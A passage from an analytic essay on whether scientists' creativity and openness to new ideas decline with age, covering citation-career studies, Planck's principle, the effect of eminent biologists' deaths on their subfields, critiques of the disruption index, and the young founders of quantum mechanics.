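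Average quality may also fall with experience even if the timing of the best paper is random. Yu, Marschke and colleagues (2023), in *Publish or Perish*, analysed 5.6 million biomedical papers from 1980 to 2009. Citations per paper appeared to rise early in a career and then decline, but the early departure of less successful scientists, which Stern warned about, can hide a decline. Suppose half of a group of beginners average 40 citations per paper and the other half average 20, so the group averages 30. If the weaker half leaves and the stronger half slips to 35, the group's average rises from 30 to 35 even though the remaining scientists average fewer citations than before.

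Yu and colleagues therefore compared each scientist's papers with their earlier ones, and the early rise disappeared. First-author papers received about 19 more citations at the very start of a scientist's career than after 30 years. For last authors, who usually run the laboratory, the difference was 14. Both differences are large, since the average paper received 29.5 citations. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for how many papers each scientist was co-authoring, so a growing load of students' papers can't fully explain it.

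The quality of a scientist's best work changed little, though, and the number of papers per year peaked after 21 to 25 years. This partly agrees with Sinatra and colleagues. But if every paper has the same chance of success, the best of ten papers a year should be better than the best of five. When output rises and the best paper gets no better, each paper's chance of success has probably fallen.

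These results create a dilemma for anyone who hires scientists. A typical scientist writes better papers at the start of a career than at the end, but the average beginner is less able than the average veteran because many less able scientists leave before becoming veterans. A young workforce therefore includes people near their best, but also the less able scientists who would later leave.

Other measures of success also depart from the rule. *Quantifying the dynamics of peak innovation in scientific careers* (2023) found that in physics and computer science, the timing of a researcher's most disruptive paper, the one that most eclipses the work it built on, isn't entirely random. *Team careers in science* (2024) found that a long-lasting team's most cited paper could come at any time, but that the team's papers had a higher average impact in the first half of its life. This is an advantage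 of new teams, whatever the age of their members.

### Where the explanations conflict

Some of the explanations can be true together. For instance, long training can delay the start of a career, and a scientist's best paper can then come at any point in that career.

Jones and Simonton disagree about whether a late start shortens a scientist's productive career or only delays it. In Simonton's model, a scientist who starts eight years later follows the same curve of output eight years later, and so produces more at 60 than an earlier starter. But the great innovators Jones studied never made up for their later start, so longer training seems to have shortened their productive careers.

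The tenure data also count against a smooth curve like Simonton's. Tripodi and colleagues found that professors' output climbed steeply until tenure and then levelled off abruptly, whether they won tenure 6 or 14 years after their doctorate. A stock of ideas should run down at the same speed regardless of when a professor is promoted. After tenure, output held up in laboratory sciences, where professors have students and grants, but declined in mathematics and sociology.

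In Simonton's model, the timing of a scientist's peak depends on the field, while Galenson argues that it depends on the person. The evidence favours Galenson. Even with biographical dates, the most conceptual and most experimental economists peaked more than ten years apart, compared with three years for prize-winning physicists and chemists.

Galenson's account could be true even if the random-impact rule holds across all physicists, because early and late peaks can average out. Suppose half of all physicists are conceptual and have a 70% chance of writing their best paper in the first half of their output, and the other half are experimental and have a 30% chance. Across all physicists the chance is 50%, as the rule predicts. Sinatra and colleagues checked the rule separately by discipline, decade and length of career, but not by kind of work. Scoring their physicists on a scale like the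 one for economists would show whether the rule holds within each type.

Biomedicine is harder for Galenson's theory to explain. Biomedical researchers mostly reason from evidence, so under his theory they should improve with experience, but Yu and colleagues found that the average quality of their papers fell from the start of their careers. Their best work didn't improve with experience either, which counts against the defence that experimental innovators build towards a few major works that an average over hundreds of papers would miss. The late peak among economists may therefore be limited to a few exceptional people, or to subjects in which a scholar can spend decades on one book.

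## Do older scientists resist new ideas?

People who argue for a young workforce assume that young scientists do well because they have no commitment to old ideas. If so, older scientists should be slower to accept new ones. People who believe this usually quote Max Planck, who wrote in his *Scientific Autobiography* (published in English in 1949) that a new scientific truth triumphs not by convincing its opponents but because "its opponents eventually die, and a new generation ..." that already knows it. In *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics*, Diamond (1980) quotes a slightly different version from 1936, in which Planck says that opponents rarely convert, and that they die out while the next generation grows up with the idea.

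Planck had in mind a dispute from the 1890s, when he argued that heat flowing from a hot body to a cold one is unlike a weight falling to the ground. A falling weight can in principle swing back up, as a pendulum does, but heat never flows back by itself. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald and his ally Georg Helm, who wanted to explain all of nature as transformations of energy, saw no basic difference between the two processes. Planck recalled that he couldn't get a hearing against men of such authority. His view eventually won through Ludwig Boltzmann's atomic theory rather than Planck's own arguments.

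Authority mattered more than age in this dispute, since Ostwald was only five years older than Planck. Both men also changed their minds about atoms. Ostwald had long denied that atoms exist, but accepted them in his mid-fifties after new experiments. Planck had also doubted atomic theory, but at 42 he adopted Boltzmann's statistical methods in the work that began quantum theory.

### Three claims in one

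Planck's principle combines three claims that need separate evidence:

- Slow acceptance: older scientists take longer than younger ones to accept a new theory.
- Blocking: eminent scientists keep rival ideas out of their fields.
- Replacement: a new theory wins only because its opponents leave and newcomers take their places.

Any of these can be true without the others. If scientists of 60 take eight years to accept a theory and scientists of 30 take four, the older ones are slower, but nearly everyone accepts it before retiring. A professor who blocks rivals may be only 45. And if nobody ever changes their mind, an opponent of 30 is as hard to persuade as one of 60 and will stay in the field much longer.

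### Slow acceptance

Darwin, who was 50 when he published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, argued, like Planck, that young scientists were more open to new ideas (Nature News, 2015). The philosopher David Hull, with Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond, tested this in a 1978 paper on how British scientists received the theory of evolution, and found that age was a minor factor. Levin, Stephan and Walker returned to the question in 1995. According to Fischer's *Max Planck on innovation and age*, the written opinions of 78 scientists between 1859 and 1869 show that age had no influence on whether they accepted evolution. Charles Lyell, the leading British geologist of the time, endorsed it at about 70.

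Diamond then studied a newer case, cliometrics, which applies economic theory and statistics to history. He classified 117 economic historians as cliometricians or not and compared their years of birth. Birth year had a statistically significant effect, but it explained less than 10% of the variation in who had accepted the approach.

That sounds negligible, but it could still allow a large gap between age groups. Suppose that half of a field is young and half is old, and that 65% of the young and 35% of the old accept a new theory. Then

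share of variation explained = (0.65 − 0.35)² = 9%.

If 65% of young scientists and 35% of old ones accepted a new idea, and the two groups were the same size, age would explain 9% of the variation in opinion. Guessing each scientist's opinion from their age would be right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Age would be a poor guide to any one person, but the young group would still be almost twice as receptive as the old one. If the rates were 55% and 45%, age would explain only 1%. Diamond's statistic is similar to this one, so "less than 10%" is consistent with anything from a trivial difference to a substantial one.

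Older scholars also had a practical reason not to take up cliometrics. Economists who study training point out that people benefit from a new skill only during the years in which they can use it. If learning statistics takes two years, a historian of 30 who retires at 65 has 33 years to benefit, and one of 60 has three. The older historian may admire the new methods and still decide not to learn them. Diamond's measure would count him as not having accepted cliometrics, even though he doesn't oppose it.

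Diamond reports other, less informative attempts. He tried to study the acceptance of marginal utility theory in economics, but the economists on his list were aged 4 to 34 when the theory appeared in 1871, so he had no older group for comparison. An unpublished study of a theory of inflation was also evidence against Planck's principle.

### Phlogiston and oxygen

In the late eighteenth century, chemists gave up the idea that burning bodies release a substance called phlogiston and came to accept Antoine Lavoisier's theory that burning bodies combine with oxygen. The sociologist Gilman McCann studied this change in *Chemistry Transformed* (1978). Two of its best-known participants, Richard Kirwan and Joseph Priestley, were both born in 1733, so age can't explain why they ended up on different sides. Kirwan built an elaborate defence of phlogiston, but it ran into contradictions and he gave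 the theory up in his late fifties. Priestley defended phlogiston until he died at 70.

Opposition to Lavoisier was also more reasonable than it now looks. Chang argues in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* that it is hard to say which theory fitted the evidence better at the time. Lavoisier thought that oxygen made acids acidic, but Henry Cavendish pointed out that chemists could not extract any oxygen from muriatic acid. (This is hydrochloric acid, which contains none.) Lavoisier also thought that the heat of a fire came from oxygen gas, but Claude-Louis Berthollet, who later became one of his most loyal allies, objected that gunpowder burns without any gas around it. In 1784 Cavendish, then in his early fifties, kept to phlogiston because, he wrote, it explained the phenomena at least as well as Lavoisier's theory did.

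The phlogiston case shows a weakness in how people test Planck's principle. Evolution, oxygen and plate tectonics all turned out to be right, so a study of their reception counts early acceptance as good judgement. Suppose ten new theories appear and only three are right. A scientist of 30 accepts all ten immediately, while a scientist of 60 accepts only the three right ones, each after two years' thought. A study of those three would record the older scientist as slow and miss the younger one's seven mistakes. A study of whether young scientists judge new ideas better would also have to include theories that failed.

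### Plate tectonics and the cost of being wrong

Older geologists accepted plate tectonics earlier than younger ones, according to a 1988 study by Peter Messeri that dated when individual geologists accepted the theory. This is the opposite of what Planck's principle predicts.

Messeri's explanation is that established scientists risk less by committing early. Geologists had good reason to think that supporting continental drift was risky. Science News' *How the Earth-shaking theory of plate tectonics was born* recounts that many geologists were hostile when Alfred Wegener proposed the idea in the 1910s, and that his critics thought it too speculative. If such a theory turns out to be wrong, a professor with a secure post who backed it suffers some embarrassment, but a junior researcher who did so may never get a job. Young researchers therefore wait until the theory is gaining acceptance,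 then adopt it in large numbers.

The reasoning is easy to put into numbers. A scientist who cares only about their career should commit to a new theory when

chance that the theory is right > loss if wrong ÷ (gain if right + loss if wrong).

Suppose any scientist gains 10 points for backing a correct theory early. If a professor would lose 2 points for being wrong, she should commit once the chance that the theory is correct passes 2 ÷ 12, or 17%. If a postdoctoral researcher would lose 20 points, he should wait until the chance passes 20 ÷ 30, or 67%. While the evidence implies a 40% chance, the supporters will be mostly professors. Once it implies an 80% chance, everyone has reason to join, and the theory will start to look like a young people's movement if the field has many young people.

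The Canadian geophysicist Tuzo Wilson fits the pattern. He argued against continental drift for years, then changed sides in his early fifties and became one of the founders of plate tectonics. The professors in Tripodi and colleagues' tenure data also fit, since they combined earlier work in more unusual ways once their jobs were safe. But professors can also lose by backing a new theory, even if it is right. Someone who has spent thirty years explaining mountains on the assumption that continents don't move may see much of that work become worthless. Messeri's explanation therefore can't predict who will move first in every field, because that depends on whether juniors' insecurity outweighs their elders' stake in the old theory.

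### Taking up new ideas in biomedicine

The best evidence that older scientists are slower to accept new ideas comes from ordinary research rather than disputes over grand theories. In *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* (2019), Packalen and Bhattacharya searched the titles and abstracts of nearly all biomedical papers published since 1946 for common words and phrases of up to three words, and identified when each first appeared (*Young scientists more likely to create and adopt innovative ideas*, Physics Today, 2015). They counted a paper as trying out a new idea if it used one of these terms soon after the term first appeared. Papers by younger researchers met this test more often.

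The study's sample is huge and doesn't depend on anyone's choice of famous cases. But most new phrases in biomedicine are probably names for things like genes, drugs and techniques, which few people oppose. A 60-year-old cardiologist who continues a long study of blood pressure while her juniors turn to a newly found receptor is slower to take up a new topic, but she hasn't rejected the receptor. The study is therefore good evidence that younger scientists move to new topics sooner, and weaker evidence that older ones refuse to be persuaded.

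The papers most likely to try out new ideas had a young first author and a more experienced last author. The finding is therefore poor support for a workforce with few experienced people.

### Replacement

Suppose a field has 100 scientists, evenly spread over 40-year careers, so that 25 leave and 25 newcomers arrive each decade. If every newcomer accepts a new theory and no existing member ever does, turnover alone gives the theory 25% support after ten years and 50% after twenty.

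Most British naturalists accepted evolution within about a decade of Darwin's book. Unless the profession grew by more than half in those ten years, some of them must have changed their minds, because replacement alone could not have produced that majority. Older converts such as Lyell also contradict the strict claim that a new idea is accepted only after its opponents die.

Replacement can play a larger part in slower changes. Chang finds that the move to oxygen was slower and less unanimous than many historians have described. Replacement also has a much larger effect in a growing field. If the field of 100 doubles in ten years, 75 of the original scientists remain beside 125 newcomers, and the theory has 62.5% support without any conversions or early deaths. A theory can win this way because it is popular with students, whether or not it is right. The newcomers then have decades left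 to work, so if conversion is rare, a fast-growing young field could be stuck with a mistake for longer than an old one.

### The deaths of eminent biologists

Whether eminent scientists block rivals is harder to test, because fields with a dominant figure may also differ from others in other ways. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, avoided this problem by studying what happens when such a figure dies. From a list of 12,935 elite life scientists in the United States, about 5% of the profession, they selected the 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. The average age at death was 61.

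The economists then had to decide which papers belonged to each star's field. Ira Herskowitz, a yeast biologist, published 12 papers as head of his laboratory in the five years before he died in 2003. Each paper defined a small subfield, made up of the papers PubMed rated as closest to it in subject. For a 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores, the database returned 72. As controls, the economists used papers by living stars of about the same age, published in the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations. They compared 3,076 subfields that lost a star with 31,142 that did not. This comparison cancels out changes common to both groups, such as the general growth of biomedicine.

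After a star died, papers in the subfield by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the controls, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Since co-authors had written about 11% of the papers, a subfield that would have produced 100 papers now produced about 9 from co-authors instead of 11, and about 97 from others instead of 89. The direct estimate for the total is a 5.2% rise, but it is too imprecise to rule out no change.

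The extra papers were later cited unusually often. Non-collaborators published about 38% more papers that ranked in the top 1% of biomedicine by citations, while the number in the bottom three-quarters hardly changed. The extra papers addressed the subfield's mainstream questions and seldom overturned established views, but they drew on newer literature from outside the subfield.

The new papers in this study came mostly from outsiders to the subfields rather than beginners, although people often cite it as proof that older scientists must die so that young ones can take over. About half of all the papers in these subfields came from scientists who had never published in the subfield before, and only 1.24% came from scientists who had never published anything. Azoulay and colleagues describe the new entrants behind the growth as "not necessarily novice scientists". In an early version of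 the analysis, they also split the papers at an average career age of 16 years and found about the same growth among younger and older teams.

### How stars keep people out

Hardly any of the stars could have blocked rivals by controlling funding or journals. In the five years before death, only three of the 452 sat on National Institutes of Health grant review panels, and another three edited journals. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge a dominant figure. After the death of a star with above-average citations, the number of papers by outsiders rose by about 13%, compared with about 4% after the death of a less-cited star.

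Outsiders did not always enter a subfield, even after a very eminent star died. For each possible barrier to entry, the table splits the subfields of the most-cited stars into a high half and a low half, and gives the change in papers by non-collaborators in each.

| Possible barrier to outsiders | Low barrier | High barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the subfield are close together in subject | +22% | +7% |
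| Its scientists mostly write papers with one another | +14% | +7% |
| Star's co-authors write many journal editorials | +16% | +9% |
| Star's co-authors sit on grant panels | +14% | −8% |
| Star's co-authors hold much of the subfield's funding | +19% | +9% |

Most of the individual comparisons are too imprecise to be conclusive, and subfields with high barriers may differ from the rest in other ways. But all five comparisons point in the same direction, which suggests that a close group of surviving colleagues can keep outsiders away from a subfield after its leader dies.

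It is unclear whether science gains from the deaths. The newcomers published no more in total than before, so their papers in the star's subfield replaced papers they would have written elsewhere. In the study's 2015 working paper, the economists concluded that stars hold on to their position "a bit too long". In the published version, they call the effect on society ambiguous and add that gatekeeping may even help a field at its beginning, when shared assumptions and methods let people build on each other's work. That is an argument for strong leaders in a preparadigmatic field, although the study has no data on such fields.

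### Age and power

Stars who died relatively young account for most of the effect, and for the older ones it was small and imprecisely estimated. If age itself made the stars an obstacle, the deaths of the oldest should have opened up their fields the most. Scientists near the end of their careers probably have less influence over what others in the field do. Planck's own complaint fits this explanation better than his slogan does, because the men he couldn't argue with were near his own age and had more authority.

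Older scientists also help their colleagues do research. The 20.7% fall in co-authors' papers partly reflects the loss of that help. Some co-authors may have moved to other topics, but earlier research found that the total output of stars' co-authors also drops, especially among those who shared the star's interests. Removing senior scientists would therefore bring in outsiders but hurt the work of the people who had been learning from and working with them.

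A young workforce does little to stop dominant researchers from blocking new ideas. One of the stars in the sample died at 34, and a researcher who is dominant at that age could discourage outsiders for another thirty years. After a star's death, the number of papers by outsiders also grew less in subfields whose members worked on similar questions or wrote mainly with one another, and people in their twenties can do both. These findings don't show whether senior machine-learning researchers have resisted alignment, but making room for outsiders would probably bring in more new ideas than keeping the field's average age low.

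## Is the work of early-career scientists more disruptive?

Younger biomedical researchers tend to take up new ideas early, but the argument for a young workforce needs evidence that young scientists also produce ideas that replace old ones. Researchers often look for this evidence with the disruption index, a citation measure that Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith proposed in 2017. Several recent studies use the index to compare scientists at different career stages, though critics dispute whether it measures disruption.

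### The disruption index

If a paper replaces the work it built on, later authors should cite it and ignore its sources. If it only adds to that work, they should cite both. To score a paper, one sorts later papers into three groups:

- *i* papers cite it but none of its sources.
- *j* papers cite it together with at least one of its sources.
- *k* papers cite at least one of its sources but not the paper itself.

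The index is then

D = (i − j) ÷ (i + j + k).

Suppose that 10 later papers cite only the paper, 4 cite it with its sources, and 6 cite only the sources. Then D = (10 − 4) ÷ 20 = 0.3. The highest possible score is 1, when all later papers cite only the paper (*China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones*, 2026). The lowest is −1, when they all cite it with its sources. Most studies count citations over five or ten years and call a paper disruptive if it scores in the top 5% or 10%.

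The score depends partly on how often the paper's sources are cited. If 600 later papers, instead of 6, had cited only the sources, D would be 6 ÷ 614, or about 0.01, even though the citations to the paper itself would be the same.

Novelty is a separate measure from disruption. A paper is novel if it links ideas or sources that people seldom combined before. Readers can judge this on the day the paper appears, but disruption depends on what other people do afterwards.

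### Disruption over a career

The best-known study of disruption and age is *Aging and the Narrowing of Scientific Innovation*, by Haochuan Cui, Yiling Lin, Lingfei Wu and James Evans, published in Science in May 2026. According to *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* (Steimer, 2026), the study covers 12.5 million scholars who published between 1960 and 2020 and had at least three publications each. Scientists' papers became less disruptive and more novel as their career age rose.

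Among 64,385 scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the chance of producing a paper in the most disruptive 10% fell sharply in every field. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (Larrègue and Gingras, 2026), a critique of the study, puts that chance at about 25% for early-career researchers.

Scientists' references also got older by about one month per career year, so someone 40 years into a career cites literature more than three years older than a beginner does. Pittwire, the University of Pittsburgh's news site, reports that the paper a scientist cites most often over a career typically appeared two years before the scientist's own first publication. Cui and colleagues also compared preprints with the published versions and found that older reviewers push authors towards older references.

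In an earlier version of the work, *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (2022), Cui, Wu and Evans found that scientists cited increasingly old work throughout their careers. This conflicts with the Quebec finding that professors' references got newer until age 40, but Cui and colleagues followed the same people over time, which is the better method for this question.

Evans told Steimer that older scientists are "largely immune to new ideas and actively fight against them". Part of the evidence is that scientists criticise other papers more often as they age. But the 2022 version counted any citation that compared or contrasted two works as criticism, and a researcher who compares results with someone else's isn't necessarily resisting a new idea. Cui and colleagues later counted only citations in which scientists challenged or questioned the earlier work or expressed a different view. Scientists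 routinely disagree with papers in print, though, so even this stricter measure doesn't necessarily show resistance to new ideas. The evidence better fits Wu's summary that "aging people are not less creative, they are just creative differently."

### The end of mandatory retirement

Until 1994, American universities could force professors to retire at 70. Cui and colleagues used the end of this rule to test whether keeping older scientists in their posts changes a country's research. Congress abolished mandatory retirement for most workers in 1986 by amending the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, but let universities keep retiring tenured professors at 70 until the end of 1993. Steimer, like Larrègue and Gingras, mistakenly attributes the change to a Supreme Court ruling. Universities and professors had seven years' notice, so 1994 is a less clean break than a sudden ruling would have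 been.

The test compared the age of references in American and British papers before and after 1994. Cui and colleagues concluded that the change caused a sustained shift towards older literature in the United States. But Larrègue and Gingras point out that the difference was statistically significant only in 1998 and 1999, when it was about 0.3 years. A defender could reply that the effect should build slowly, because each year only one more group of professors reaches 70 and stays.

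Even 0.3 years looks too large for that explanation, though. At one month per career year, a scientist 45 years into a career cites literature about 3.3 years older than one who is five years in. If the only change was that professors over 70 kept posts that would have gone to young scientists, they would have had to write

0.3 ÷ 3.3 = 9%

of all American papers by 1999. If careers were spread evenly from age 25 to 70 and nobody retired after 1993, people aged 70 to 75 would make up only 10% of the profession by then. Nearly all of them would have had to stay and publish as much as their younger colleagues. Their influence on co-authors and on the papers they reviewed could account for some of the 0.3 years, but the test can't separate that influence from other differences between the two countries.

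Larrègue and Gingras also compared more years and found that references had been getting older in both the United States and Britain long before 1994, with no visible break in that year. In the data Cui and colleagues used, the American and British figures began to diverge around 1989. In another database, Web of Science, the average age of references for 1995–2024 was 10 years in the United States and 9.9 in Britain. France, Germany and Switzerland still have mandatory retirement for professors, but none scores higher on disruption than the United States.

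This test measured the age of references, not disruption, so even a clear result would not have shown that retiring older scientists makes a country's research more disruptive.

### Teams of beginners

*Beginner's Charm* (Kamal and Baten, 2025) looked at teams instead of individual careers. It analysed more than 29 million articles from 1941 to 2020 and counted how many of each paper's authors had never published before. Papers with a larger share of these beginners tended to be more disruptive. The pattern held in all 19 disciplines and all eight decades, and all-beginner teams had the highest disruption scores.

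The relationship is consistent but weak. The correlation between the share of beginners and a paper's disruption rank was 0.11, so the share of beginners accounts for about 1% of the variation (0.11² = 0.012). The correlation was 0.002 for the share of authors one to ten years past their first paper, and −0.08 for the share with eleven years or more. A workforce of people one to ten years into their careers would therefore gain almost nothing from this effect.

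Papers by teams with many beginners also received fewer citations overall. The exception was their most disruptive papers, which tended to be highly cited.

Two of Kamal and Baten's results don't fit Cui and colleagues' account, in which young scientists disrupt and older ones recombine. Teams with more beginners also combined sources in more unusual ways, so they were more novel as well as more disruptive. The share of beginners had no systematic relationship with the age of a paper's references, so experienced scientists' attachment to old literature can't explain why teams with more beginners scored higher.

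Beginners cited less popular sources, which could raise their scores even if their work was no more original. Few later papers cite an obscure source, so *k* is small and D moves further from zero. A first-time author who misses the famous papers on a topic could therefore look more disruptive than an expert who cites them all.

### What the index picks up

Larrègue and Gingras argue that the index detects changes in whom people cite, which can have many causes besides a scientific breakthrough. If only three later papers count toward a paper's score, and two cite it but not its sources while the third cites both, the paper scores (2 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33. That is higher than the score of the paper in the first example.

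Their most striking evidence comes from Cui and colleagues' own data on countries. Cui and colleagues reported that countries with younger scientific workforces, such as China and India, produce more disruptive work, but did not discuss the countries at the top of the list.

| Country | Average career age of authors | Papers with a positive index |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 5.2 years | 57.5% |
| Nigeria | 5.5 years | 56% |
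| China | 5.4 years | 26.9% |

The scientific workforces of China, Iraq and Nigeria are about equally young, but the share of disruptive papers in Iraq and Nigeria is twice China's. Greater originality probably doesn't explain this difference. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that the index may reflect the circumstances of small or underfunded research systems, or researchers citing local work instead of internationally known references.

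This is a serious objection to ranking countries by the index. It is a weaker objection to comparisons within a career, because a scientist who stays in one country doesn't switch from Iraqi to American citation habits with age. But a scientist's citation habits can change over a career, and some of those changes affect the index.

The length of the reference list is an example. Suppose a later paper that cites an earlier one has a 10% chance of also citing each of the earlier paper's sources, independently of the others. The more sources the earlier paper lists, the less likely the later paper is to cite none of them. The table leaves out *k*, so the score is (i − j) ÷ (i + j).

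| Sources listed | Later papers that cite none of them | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 0.18 |
| 10 | 35% | −0.30 |
| 30 | 4% | −0.92 |

This problem seems to have produced one of the index's most famous results, that small teams disrupt science while large teams develop it. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) re-examined about 60 million publications. Small teams were more disruptive on the standard index, but large teams were more disruptive among papers with similar numbers of references. The age results could also shrink or reverse if scientists write longer reference lists as they get older.

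Missing data can also raise a score. If a database has no record of a paper's references, *j* and *k* are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. This problem is central to a dispute over a 2023 Nature paper by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, which reported that science became much less disruptive between 1945 and 2010. Holst and colleagues attribute the decline to gaps in the data. Park and colleagues defend their finding in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), and the two groups continued the argument in Nature in 2026. In *Disruption eruption*, Curry and Waltman (2026) argue that the dispute shows that the study of science needs more open research methods.

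Missing references are common enough to matter for studies of age. About 10% of the 26 million papers from the OpenAlex database examined in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (Fang and Evans, 2025) had no recorded references. If a study kept such papers, they could fill the entire top 5% of disruption scores. Researchers can exclude them, but correcting for papers with only some of their references missing is harder.

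Fang and Evans also raise a deeper problem with the disruption index. Authors often cite a paper without its sources because they are using it as a tool, but the index treats such a citation as a sign that the paper displaced earlier work. For example, the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, used a technique called layer normalisation and cited the paper on it without discussing the research around it. Fang and Evans found that about 74% of the citations that count as disruptive are of this type. They built a separate index for papers that later authors cite together with the work that grew out of them, and it identified Nobel-winning papers better than the disruption index did.

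Evans co-wrote both this study and the one in Science. If most "disruptive" citations are to tools and other reusable components, the decline with age may be partly because older scientists produce fewer of them. That would be a real difference between young and old scientists, but it has little to do with commitment to old ideas.

### Disruption and the calendar

If average disruption scores fall over time for any reason, nearly every scientist's work will seem to become less disruptive as they age, even if age has no effect.

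*Quantifying the dynamics of peak disruption in scientific careers* (Li, Livan and Righi, 2025) tested whether scientists publish their most disruptive paper early, using 27,641 computer scientists and 34,526 physicists with long careers. It compared the timing of each person's most disruptive paper with chance, using the same shuffling method that Sinatra and colleagues used for citations. With the ordinary disruption index, people in both fields peaked earlier than chance would predict. When each paper was scored relative to others from the same year, computer scientists peaked later than chance would predict. Among physicists, more people than expected peaked in their first two years, but more also peaked late, and there was no clear overall difference from chance.

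In *Scientists disrupt less but more persistently with career aging*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied 206,130 scientists from many fields whose careers lasted more than 40 years. The scientists' chance of publishing a paper in the most disruptive 5% fell with career age, even after adjustment for the year of publication.

### Disruption that lasts

A paper can displace earlier work and then be displaced itself a few years later, so Deng and colleagues also counted papers whose disruption lasts. These papers are among the top 5% at displacing their sources and among the 5% that later work displaces least. Later authors cite such a paper without citing its sources, and they keep citing it alongside newer work that builds on it. Deng, Gu and colleagues (2025) had found in *The critical role of persistent disruption in advancing science* that these papers are more likely to win awards,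 so the measure seems to capture something scientists value.

The chance of publishing a paper of this type rose from about 1% at the start of a career to about 2.2% after 40 years. This can happen even if disruption falls overall. Suppose 10% of a scientist's early papers are highly disruptive and one in ten of those stays disruptive. If only 6% of her late papers are highly disruptive but more than a third of those stay disruptive, her chance of writing a paper with lasting disruption has more than doubled, from 1% to over 2%.

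Deng and colleagues attribute the rise to experience. Among scientists at the same career age, those who had published the most were more likely to produce lasting disruption than those who had published the least. But a paper's disruption may also last because its author is famous. Among papers with similar disruption scores, those by more senior scientists received more citations, more attention on social media and more grants.

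The first highly disruptive papers of 362 Nobel laureates typically came about six years before their prize-winning work. Deng and colleagues take this gap as a sign that early ability needs experience to mature. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who writes several disruptive papers will usually write the first one before the best one, whether or not experience helps.

Authorship is another difficulty. Balazs Aczel of Eötvös Loránd University notes that a young scientist with a disruptive idea may invite a senior colleague to sign the paper for strategic reasons. Sam Arts of KU Leuven warns that a paper can last in the citation record without its ideas having a lasting influence. *资深科学家的颠覆性成果“更长久”* (Wang Fang, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, quotes them both. The study also includes only people who kept publishing for more than 40 years, so it can't show how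 beginners who later left compare with veterans.

The exceptions were computer science and mathematics, where the chance of lasting disruption fell with career age. Deng and colleagues suggest that breakthroughs in these fields depend more on individual insight and less on experience, resources or reputation. Much alignment research is a kind of computer science, so this exception may matter more for alignment than the general pattern. Li and colleagues' adjusted result for computer scientists favours later-career researchers instead. Both results could be right, because Deng and colleagues measured the chance of lasting disruption, while Li and colleagues measured the timing of a person's single most disruptive paper.

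### Scientists who change fields

How quickly disruption declines also depends on how widely a scientist ranges. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, measured this by counting the fields that a scientist had entered, *F*, after publishing *N* papers. The count grows roughly as

F ∝ N^β,

where a higher β means that the scientist keeps entering new fields. Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics, computer science and philosophy, had a β of 0.72. The physicist Giovanni Abbiendi had a β of 0.23. Between the first paper and the hundredth, the number of fields grows about 28-fold at Simon's rate and about 3-fold at Abbiendi's.

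Lin and colleagues then compared 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years. Disruption declined with career age in every group, but the quarter with the highest β (whom they call generalists) remained much more disruptive than the quarter with the lowest (specialists). Late-career generalists were about as disruptive as specialists starting their careers.

The comparison is per paper. Generalists publish fewer papers, so specialists may still produce a larger number of highly disruptive papers each year. Generalists also write alone more often, and if their papers have shorter reference lists, the index will overstate their advantage.

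Lin and colleagues' explanation is that each move to a new subject makes a scientist a newcomer again and weakens the attachment to what they learned in training. Their finding that generalists rely less on literature from early in their careers supports this. Breadth of knowledge alone doesn't seem to be the reason, since papers that drew on more fields were less likely to be disruptive, and teams of generalists were more disruptive than other teams even when both cited the same number of fields. If Lin and colleagues are right, a research group would gain more from adding a 55-year-old physicist who has changed subject several times than from adding specialists in several subjects.

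## Why were the founders of quantum mechanics so young?

People who say that young scientists make revolutions often have in mind quantum mechanics, the theory of how atoms, electrons and light behave. A small group of European physicists worked out its foundations between 1925 and 1927. So many of them were in their early twenties that the subject got the nickname *Knabenphysik*, German for "boys' physics" (The Wire, 2017). But the group also included Max Born, aged 42, and Erwin Schrödinger, aged 38, and it built on 25 years of work by others.

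### What the young physicists inherited

Max Planck introduced the constant *h* in 1900, at 42, in a formula for the light that hot bodies give off. Five years later Albert Einstein, at 26, argued that light comes in packets, or quanta, each with energy *h* times the light's frequency. In 1913 Niels Bohr, at 27, applied quanta to the atom. In his model an electron can circle the nucleus only in certain orbits, numbered *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and it emits light when it jumps to a lower one. This explained why hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies, which spectroscopists had been measuring for decades.

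The model contradicted classical physics, in which a circling electron emits light at the frequency of its own orbit. Bohr connected the two with his correspondence principle, which requires quantum results to approach classical ones when *n* is large. In hydrogen, a jump from orbit *n* to the next one down gives light with a frequency proportional to

1/(n − 1)² − 1/n²,

while the electron's own orbital frequency, in the same units, is 2/n³. For *n* = 2 these are 0.75 and 0.25, so classical physics is badly wrong. For *n* = 100 they differ by only 1.5%. Physicists used the principle to guess quantum formulas, looking for ones that turned into the known classical formula at large *n*.

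By 1924 the guessing had stopped working. According to Physics Today's *Demythologizing quantum history* (2025), the theory could not accurately model the spectrum of anything heavier than ionised helium. Bohr, his younger colleague Hendrik Kramers and an American visitor, John Slater, proposed that atoms conserve energy only on average. Walter Bothe and Hans Geiger soon refuted this with an experiment showing that energy was conserved in each collision between light and an electron.

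Older physicists were giving up electron orbits before Werner Heisenberg's breakthrough. Heilbron and Rovelli (2023), in *Matrix Mechanics Mis-Prized*, describe how Arnold Sommerfeld, the Munich professor who had done most to extend Bohr's model, stopped using orbits to explain complex spectra in the 1924 edition of his textbook, when he was about 55. That year Max Born called for a theory built only from observable quantities. Born and his former student Pascual Jordan stated the principle in a paper they submitted in June 1925, a month before Heisenberg handed Born the manuscript that made it work.

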